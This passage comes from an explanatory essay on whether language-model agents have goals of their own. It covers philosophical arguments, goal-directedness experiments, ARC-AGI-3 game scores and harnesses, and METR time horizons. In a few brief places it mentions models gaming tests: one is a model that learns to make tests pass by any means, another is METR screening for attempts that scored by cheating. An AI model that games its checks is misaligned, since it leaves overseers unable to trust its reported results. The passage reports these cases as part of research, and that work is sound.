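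The conclusion follows only if a goal that comes from outside can't also be one's own. An employee may get every task from her manager, such as processing the March invoices, and we still consider her an agent. Defenders of the argument can reply that she took the job for her own reasons, such as paying the rent, and that she could refuse a task or resign. They can say that she adopts the manager's goals because they serve hers, whereas an LLM has no goals of its own that following a prompt could serve.

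But a model's training also directs it. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Everitt and colleagues note that trained objectives can conflict with the task in the prompt. When a model refuses to write a threatening letter, something other than the instruction is guiding it. The prompt is like a task a manager gives an employee, and training is like the employee's upbringing.

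An AI's trained goals come from outside it, but many human goals also have outside origins. People evolved to feel hunger, fear and concern for what others think of them, and they acquire other goals from parents and schools. If an outside origin disqualified a goal, people would have hardly any of their own. Sebo warned at the symposium against applying stricter standards to AI than to humans, who are also products of biology and society. Even Barandiaran and colleagues, whose definition excludes most machines, accept that a norm can originate in society as long as the individual internalises it, acts by it, and succeeds or fails by it.

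The premise about ownership therefore needs a basis other than origin, and one candidate is that the outcome matters to the agent. Barandiaran told the symposium that current AI may be "intelligence without agency", because LLMs lack the self-maintaining organisation that makes outcomes good or bad for a living thing. LLMs do differ from people in this way, but bodily survival can't be the only thing that makes outcomes matter, since hunger strikers damage their bodies in pursuit of a goal. The 2009 paper allows for such cases by including norms that sustain a psychological or cultural form of life. That makes it harder to explain why no machine could have such norms, even if present ones don't.

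Agency may also require stability. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that LLM agents aren't agents in the normal sense, because the underlying model keeps no record between sessions, may answer the same prompt differently each time, and can act differently after a slight change in wording. Several agents can also run on one model, which makes it unclear what has the goal.

The lack of memory between sessions is the weakest of these points. Henry Molaison couldn't remember the previous day either, and nobody would conclude that he had no goals. A model's weights, which encode whatever aims training gave it, are also the same in every session. Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem, because a goal that disappears when someone rephrases a sentence is hardly the system's own. Experiments are needed to determine how often that happens, and Perrier and Bennett call for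 measuring such properties before, during and after deployment.

People can also reject a goal they grew up with. A model with fixed weights can write a persuasive criticism of its own instructions, but it loses that criticism when the session ends unless the harness saves it. This may be the most important difference between upbringing and training. It results from the difficulty with continual learning, not from where the goals came from.

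### Is predicting text a goal?

All of this assumes that LLMs have goals of some sort. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued at the symposium that they don't, because they reproduce statistical patterns in language and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued more specifically in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token is not a goal about the world. Someone with a goal tries to change something, he said, but the text used in pretraining already exists, so a model's predictions can't affect what comes next.

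Sutton is right about pretraining, but developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks. His textbook with Andrew Barto, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote, describes the reinforcement learning problem as learning from interaction what to do to maximise a numerical reward. For example, when a model practises fixing faulty programs, its output changes the program, and training favours the changes that fix the fault.

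This reply shows that LLM training can involve goals, but not which goals the model acquires. Evolution favoured people who had surviving children, but people ended up wanting many other things. Similarly, a model rewarded for passing tests may have learned to write correct programs, or to get tests to pass by any available means. In Sutton's own account, an agent also keeps learning from the results of its actions, which a released model usually doesn't do.

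### Tasks that people and a model made up

*Mind the Gap* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model chooses goals as a person would when nobody assigns it a task. The study asked 176 people to imagine a room with ordinary objects, such as pens and chairs, and to invent at least three ways to pass the time with them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, received the same request. A second version of the prompt also included one participant's values and thinking style.

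| Share of tasks | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with a participant's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation and household activities | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Music | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| More than one player, when another person was in the room | 58% | 29% | 24% |

People suggested pillow fights and guessing games, while GPT-4o more often suggested music, writing and other mental activities. People who valued novelty and change also invented tasks that independent raters found more novel and more fun. Giving the model a person's profile didn't reproduce such patterns, and it made the model's tasks slightly less sociable. Lu and colleagues conclude that describing someone's values in a prompt is no substitute for having values that regulate what one does.

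The raters nevertheless found GPT-4o's tasks more novel and more fun than the human ones. This comparison slightly favours the model, because the raters rated only its first task for each profile but all 575 human tasks, including people's second and third ideas.

The study is better evidence about whether GPT-4o imitates people well than about whether it can have goals of its own. An agent without a body might reasonably prefer music to a pillow fight. The people and the model were also both answering a request, and neither had to carry out what they proposed. A more direct test would be to leave an agent running for a week without instructions and see whether it took up a project and stuck to it. GPT-4o is also much less capable than the best current models.

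### Measuring whether a model uses its abilities

Researchers know more about how well models pursue goals that people give them. A low score on such a task could mean that the model lacks the necessary skill or that it doesn't apply the skill it has. Everitt and colleagues separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what its own abilities would allow:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

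GD stands for goal-directedness, $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ is the average result of acting at random, and $R_c$ is the best average result possible with the model's abilities. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, even if they are limited, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by about 10%. For a 9-centimetre block, a single measurement would be off by about 0.9 centimetres, and the average of nine measurements by only 0.3. With five blocks to choose from, two random ones make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. Suppose that a model measures well enough to average 17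 but only averages 16. Its goal-directedness is then

$$\frac{16 - 15}{17 - 15} = 0.5$$

To find $R_c$, Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated thousands of towers by adding errors of that size to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, or build the towers despite random disruptions.

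They tested eight models in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to full goal-directedness, but most didn't, usually because they measured too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when it needed the height to build a tower than when measuring the height was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one.

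Goal-directedness differed from skill. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait and counts somewhat against Perrier and Bennett's view that agents lack lasting properties. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that the answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

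The name "goal-directedness" may suggest more about motivation than the experiment can show. A model might skip measurements because training has taught it to be brief, in which case it is pursuing a different goal rather than none. Or it may find it hard to do several things at once, although the researchers' records show that the models nearly always knew the right approach. The experiment also had no human participants, and people cut corners too, so we can't tell from the scores whether models fall short of them.

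Arghal and colleagues studied both a model's behaviour and its internal workings. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model did worse on larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

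The model behaved less sensibly when there was a key but no door. It picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Perhaps keys usually matter in the games and stories it learned from. Its behaviour therefore fits a mixture of pursuing the goal and following an association. A test that counted only whether the model reached the goal would miss this.

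The researchers also trained small networks, called *probes*, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and some of the moves the model was about to make. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. So a wrong move can be a reasonable attempt to reach the goal based on a mistaken map, which an observer couldn't tell from behaviour alone. These results make it harder to argue that the model only reproduces patterns in language, though they don't show that it wants anything.

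The model had access to the whole grid and its goal from the start. Arghal and colleagues chose this set-up partly because LLM agents, including frontier models, did poorly when they had access to only part of a grid, and often revisited the same places. ARC-AGI-3 is even harder in one respect, because it doesn't state the goal.

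## Working out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small computer games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the older grid puzzles, released it in March 2026 to test four abilities, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player has to explore, because the screen reveals little until the player acts. It has to model the rules well enough to predict what an action will do, and work out what counts as winning. Then it has to plan how to win and change the plan when something unexpected happens.

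The designers tried to keep general knowledge out of the games. As in the grid puzzles, a player needs only basic ideas, such as that things fall and that some things move with a purpose. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and their names are codes that reveal nothing about them. A model like GPT-OSS-20B, which collected keys it had no use for, would therefore find no recognisable keys to collect.

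### One game, turn by turn

On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, click on a cell, or undo the last move. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help, and thinking doesn't count as a move. A model receives the grid as text and learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

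In the game cd82, the screen includes a container, some paint and a target picture in the top left corner. To complete the level, the player must turn the container the right way and then dip it, so that the paint reproduces the picture. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes an attempt in which Claude Opus 4.7 began well. The model had worked out by turn 4 that one key rotates the container, and by turn 6 that another applies the paint. It only had to connect these two facts with the picture.

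Opus never made the connection and scored zero. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished all six levels.

The first level of a game is easy enough that random moves occasionally solve it. Later levels introduce new rules and combine them with the old ones, so a player who got through the first level by luck soon gets stuck.

### How well people play

ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public in San Francisco, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, from the same month, reports 458. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. Usually about ten people tried each game, and each person tried it once. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

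As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% often given for human performance therefore describes the panel, not the average player. People finished 42% of recorded attempts (145 of 342) at the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. The newsletter writer Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%, but these records contradict that claim.

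### How the scoring works

The score depends on action efficiency, so finishing a level isn't enough. If a typical person needs $h$ actions for a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The second case can't arise in an official run, because ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human count to save money, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. (The formula printed in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text gives 115%.)

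Levels are weighted by their number, so the third counts three times as much as the first. In ka59, a game with seven levels, the first is worth 1/28 of the total. Opus 4.7 completed only that level, in 37 actions, and scored 2.04% for the game, which implies that a typical person needed about 28 actions to complete it.

ARC Prize changed its definition of a typical person in April 2026. At first, $h$ was the action count of the second-best player on each level, and no level could score above 100%. But one game had an early choice that could put the lowest count out of reach, so a single lucky player could set a standard that careful play couldn't match. The cap also meant that someone who easily beat the standard on every level but one still scored below 100% overall. ARC Prize moved the baseline to the median player and raised the cap for a level to 115%, so that a very good level can make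 up for a slightly poor one. It estimated that the changes moved scores at the time by about half a percentage point.

The change matters more now that models score close to 100%, because a model no longer has to match the second-best person to get a perfect score. The new baseline is still stricter than it sounds, since the median covers only people who completed the level. If two people out of ten finish a game, the baseline for its last level is the slower of those two.

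### What went wrong in the first months

The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In May, ARC Prize examined 160 recorded runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding assistants compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common error was the one in cd82, where the model identified what an action did but didn't turn that into a rule it could use to plan. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. In ls20, the player carries a symbol across a map and has to transform it until it matches another. GPT-5.5 guessed that this might be Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks, and used its moves to test that guess.

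Some models also won a level without understanding why. In ka59, Opus 4.7 wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character, but it still finished the first level. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to try to fill them.

The two models failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and stick to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it. In ar25, a game about reflections, it identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Some of that indecision may have come from the harness, which OpenAI later found made its models reinterpret the game on every turn.

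### From 0.5% to 100%

Scores rose very quickly from July, but the published figures come from different sets of games and different harnesses. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models, and 55 fully private ones for its open competition.

There are also two official harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses each company's own features for managing memory. For OpenAI's models, it keeps their private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises older material when the record gets long.

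ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 but not the harness used. In a report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December, Faisal attributes that score to the adapter and also gives the standard figures.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
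| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Adapter | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | Standard | 81.2% |
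| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Adapter | 100% |

On the public games, OpenAI's change of harness roughly tripled the score, from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder compared the 38.3% with the 7.8% and the 30.2%, which both come from the harder semi-private games. The comparison with 7.8% wrongly suggests a fivefold rise. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, similarly compared GPT-6's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous gain for two months.

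Scores have also risen fast in the open competition, where entrants must publish their systems. In a preview contest in 2025, the best entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It relied mostly on search, guided by what it had learned about which actions changed the screen. In December 2026 the research group Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the team behind Fields Model finished 1.40 points behind, according to its press release. The $700,000 grand prize for this track is still unclaimed.

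### GPT-6 Astra's notes

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 reduced each game to a compact description in symbols it invented as it played. One of its notes reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, that it is carrying nothing, and its direction. In another game, the model wrote its plan as a sequence of short commands to lengthen or shorten coloured mechanisms, and listed the coordinates of each control so that it could turn the plan into clicks.

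Notes like these address the most common failure seen in May. Opus 4.7, for example, identified that a key rotated the container but didn't use that fact. Once a model has written each rule as an operation with a definite effect, it can test a sequence of operations in its reasoning before making any moves. Other models had written similar notes, but ARC Prize found GPT-6's unusually precise and dense.

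With the adapter, GPT-6 used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once frontier models understand a game, they generally finish it in about as many moves as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after models could finish the games, because a model might need far more exploration, as brute-force methods do.

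Those results concern action efficiency rather than data efficiency, because ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves made during the game and not the model's training.

The run in which GPT-6 scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid human participants about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a $5 bonus if they finished it.

### How much of the rise is memory?

In July, OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol could barely play these much simpler games when it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. The company found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, its oldest part disappeared too.

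Under that limit, the record holds only about 42 grids, because each grid takes up 4,096 characters at one character per cell. A person needs about 50 moves for the sixth level of vc33 alone. By the end of such a level, a model would no longer have a record of how the level began or of anything in the first five levels.

Fixing both problems raised GPT-5.6's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. The weights were the same, so lost memory explains a large part of the poor result, but not all of it, since 38.3% is still below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester.

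GPT-6's scores show the effect of memory even more clearly, because ARC Prize tested the model at six settings for how much it reasons.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the reasoning setting hardly matters. In the standard harness, more reasoning generally helps a great deal, probably because the model has to reconstruct so much on each turn. However, the model did better there with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because it then does its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

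People disagree about which harness is fair. ARC Prize originally excluded special harnesses from its official scores because of an experiment with researchers at Duke University, who built one around a few of the public games. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with their harness and 0.0% without it, but on bp35 it scored 0.0% either way. If a harness contains strategies for particular games, the score partly reflects the work of the people who wrote it. In a reply to OpenAI reported by The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder Chollet said that anything designed for the test is off limits, but general settings that every customer can use are acceptable if the tester reports them. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, although it still thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness.

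The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the participants in San Francisco had no notepad but did keep their train of thought between moves. The standard harness has the advantage of being identical for all models, which helps when comparing them with one another. GPT-6.2 leads with the adapter, and Fable 5.2 leads without it.

Better memory can't explain the whole rise, because scores in the standard harness also went from 0.50% to 81.2% in eight months. ARC Prize did change that harness slightly after Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, rewriting the prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The new wording may have helped later models, but it was already in place when scores climbed from July to November.

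### Better reasoning or more practice?

ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's jump to 30.2% to stronger logical reasoning. The model solved five public games that no model had solved before, and it worked out equations for reflections on its own. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives another possible explanation. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model whose developers could have known the format of ARC-AGI-3 during development. They could have trained it on many similar puzzles and rewarded it for exploring, finding rules and correcting its mistakes. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

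Models are less likely to have memorised the test games themselves. ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones, and treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both at half the length of two separate programs. One of the designers told Push to Talk, in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, that the competition's games run only on the foundation's own servers. But the semi-private games pass through the companies' systems during testing, so a small risk of leaks remains.

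A better way to detect practice is to test models on puzzle games that developers have had less reason to train for. Guanghan Ning did this with Witness, a private set of interactive games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making its first move. It couldn't have worked them out by reasoning before any play, so it presumably recognised a familiar type of puzzle. In another game, which combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

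Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that a conventional puzzle may not test novelty, and that one bad result on an unusual game could be an exception. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

The Witness results fit a mixture of the two explanations. Opus 5 improved at unfamiliar games in general, and improved more at games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Ning's comparison predates GPT-6, so it is unclear how far this applies to that model.

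Results on the older puzzles also suggest that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends on something more specific than general reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% and 81.7%), but 72.44% and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The difference could come from training on interactive tasks, or from the harness, which the list of results doesn't specify.

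The scores would still have some value if the models had practiced on similar games, since the people in the study had presumably played games before too. But, as with BabyVision's picture puzzles, skill from practice may not carry over to other tasks, such as using unfamiliar office software.

### Fixed goals in closed games

When ARC Prize released the test, it said that it doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of AGI. It describes the games as narrow in scope and format, with deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. In a deterministic game, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, so one careful experiment can settle a question. One experiment may not be enough in office work, where a clerk who phones a supplier twice with the same question may get two different answers.

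The goals are also less open than the term "goal-setting" suggests. The prompt tells the player to win, and a designer has already decided what winning means. Discovering that goal is hard, and almost every model failed to do it in March. But the player doesn't have to decide what is worth doing, whereas the clerk had to decide to look into the late payments. Every game also has an end, which its designers meant people to reach within about 20 minutes, and completing a level confirms that the player was making progress.

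ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that the benchmark will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", using tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

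## Carrying out long and open-ended work

Most jobs take longer than a game in ARC-AGI-3 and give less feedback. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On software tasks that a program can score, the longest horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. Models have done much worse on work that takes judgement to assess.

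### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first times people on its tasks. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, because $\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 2$. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from trial runs of the task.

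A model then attempts each task six times in a harness. Programs score the attempts, and people review any that seem to have earned their score by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success on a task of length $t$:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, since the formula gives one half when $t = h$, and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 1, the curve predicts these success rates:

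| Task length | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

With this $\beta$, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures. The odds are 1 to 1 at the 50% point and 4 to 1 at the 80% point, so a task at the 80% point is a quarter as long as one at the 50% point, or 30 minutes. For 99% success the odds are 99 to 1, so the task can last little more than a minute. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

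Real curves are often flatter, which puts the two points further apart. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found 80% horizons about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

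Accumulating mistakes alone can't explain such a large difference. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, its success rate would fall as $2^{-t/h}$, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The actual curves are flatter, probably because tasks of the same length vary a lot in how hard they are for a model. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

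A time horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes people, not by how long a model can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. By a long task, METR means something like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. It doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

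### From one hour to 27

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put the time horizon of the best model of March 2025 at about 50 minutes. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months is about five doublings, or one every four months, though the set of tasks changed. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

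METR needed harder tasks because the old ones had become too easy for models. By May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours. Longer tasks are also expensive to time. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

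The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If METR measured horizons of $h_1$ and $h_2$ some months apart, the doubling time is

$$T = \frac{\text{months between them}}{\log_2 (h_2 / h_1)}$$

If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the horizons are wrong by that factor too, but their growth rate is unaffected. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate would be affected if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

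The reanalysis also shows that people sometimes fail at these tasks. METR bases its task times only on successful attempts, so if one person finishes in two hours and another gives up after six, the task still counts as two hours long. Taking the failures into account raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Because skilled people also fail some of the time, a 50% success rate on 27-hour tasks doesn't mean that a model performs at half the human level.

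METR acknowledges that nearly all its tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that they require no background knowledge of a particular workplace. A two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project might need much less time. *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay by Witkin, quotes METR's list of further differences from real work: the tasks in the original study were scored automatically and involved no other agents, few required using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalized mistakes.

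METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains* (2025) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, those for computer use would take 19 to 24 months to reach the current software level. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, so a model may be about two years behind in one kind of work while improving about as fast.

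### Success on real jobs

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at the work their own staff need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks without help.

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can turn these figures into rough horizons. If the two groups stand for tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2.2 hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. Each curve is fitted to only two numbers and has to be extended from tasks of several hours to tasks of several minutes, so the 80% figures are especially uncertain.

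In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses more of the data and reaches a similar result. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for Google. Extending METR's trend with a general index of model ability would give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concludes that benchmark charts badly mislead people about what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

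Part of the gap comes from how the two sides count human time. A specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster than the people METR hires, so a task that counts as ten hours for METR could count as one hour at OpenAI. Familiarity could explain most of the gap at 50% success, where METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the rough figure of 2.2 hours for OpenAI, but it can't explain the factor of 33 at 80% success. Naam's criticism is therefore stronger for jobs that need reliable results than for jobs where somebody can check the work and try again.

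Success also varies widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run trained models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. These comparisons don't control for task length, but they are some evidence against the idea that agents do best wherever a program can check the result, because code is easier to test than a message to a colleague.

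Agents that often fail when working alone can still be very useful to people who supervise them. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's internal index of model ability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, and judged that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The evidence is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic removed most of the material that METR found most informative from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam also cites two economists who think that higher spending explains much of the increase.

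In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models as agents on real tasks from its work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, according to its *Our latest work*. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general ability. The standard is demanding, since Epoch's employees know its methods and readers, but a company deciding who should do a job would apply a similar one.

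### Work that a program can't mark

METR's November report also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) recounts. The test-design result is harder to interpret without knowing how many human designs the staff would have found useful.

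One explanation for these weak results is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each attempt. No program can check a research plan whose value will only become clear in a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures of ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It cautions that progress on other abilities may not have sped up.

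Easy checking also helps an agent correct mistakes while it works. A clerk who reconciles the company's accounts can see whether the totals match, and look for the mistake if they don't. If she writes to a supplier to repair a damaged relationship, she may never find out which sentence caused offence. An agent that can't tell what went wrong can't correct it just by repeating the work.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents' ability to do research without relying on automatic marking in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Those authors know the problems better than almost anyone, but they may favour their own approach. Because the study used only two questions, it is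 better evidence of where agents fail than of how often they fail.

Submitting AI-written papers to scientific conferences is a less informative test. Reviewers are overworked and often disagree, and an accepted paper doesn't show how many others from the same system were rejected.

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a question, and METR also set the goal in its two judgement tasks, so a lack of goals of their own can't explain the models' failures. The models fell short at deciding what would count as a good result, which is closer to interpreting a vague goal than to inventing one. None of these studies tested whether an agent would find a worthwhile problem if nobody gave it one.

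### Inventing a better training method

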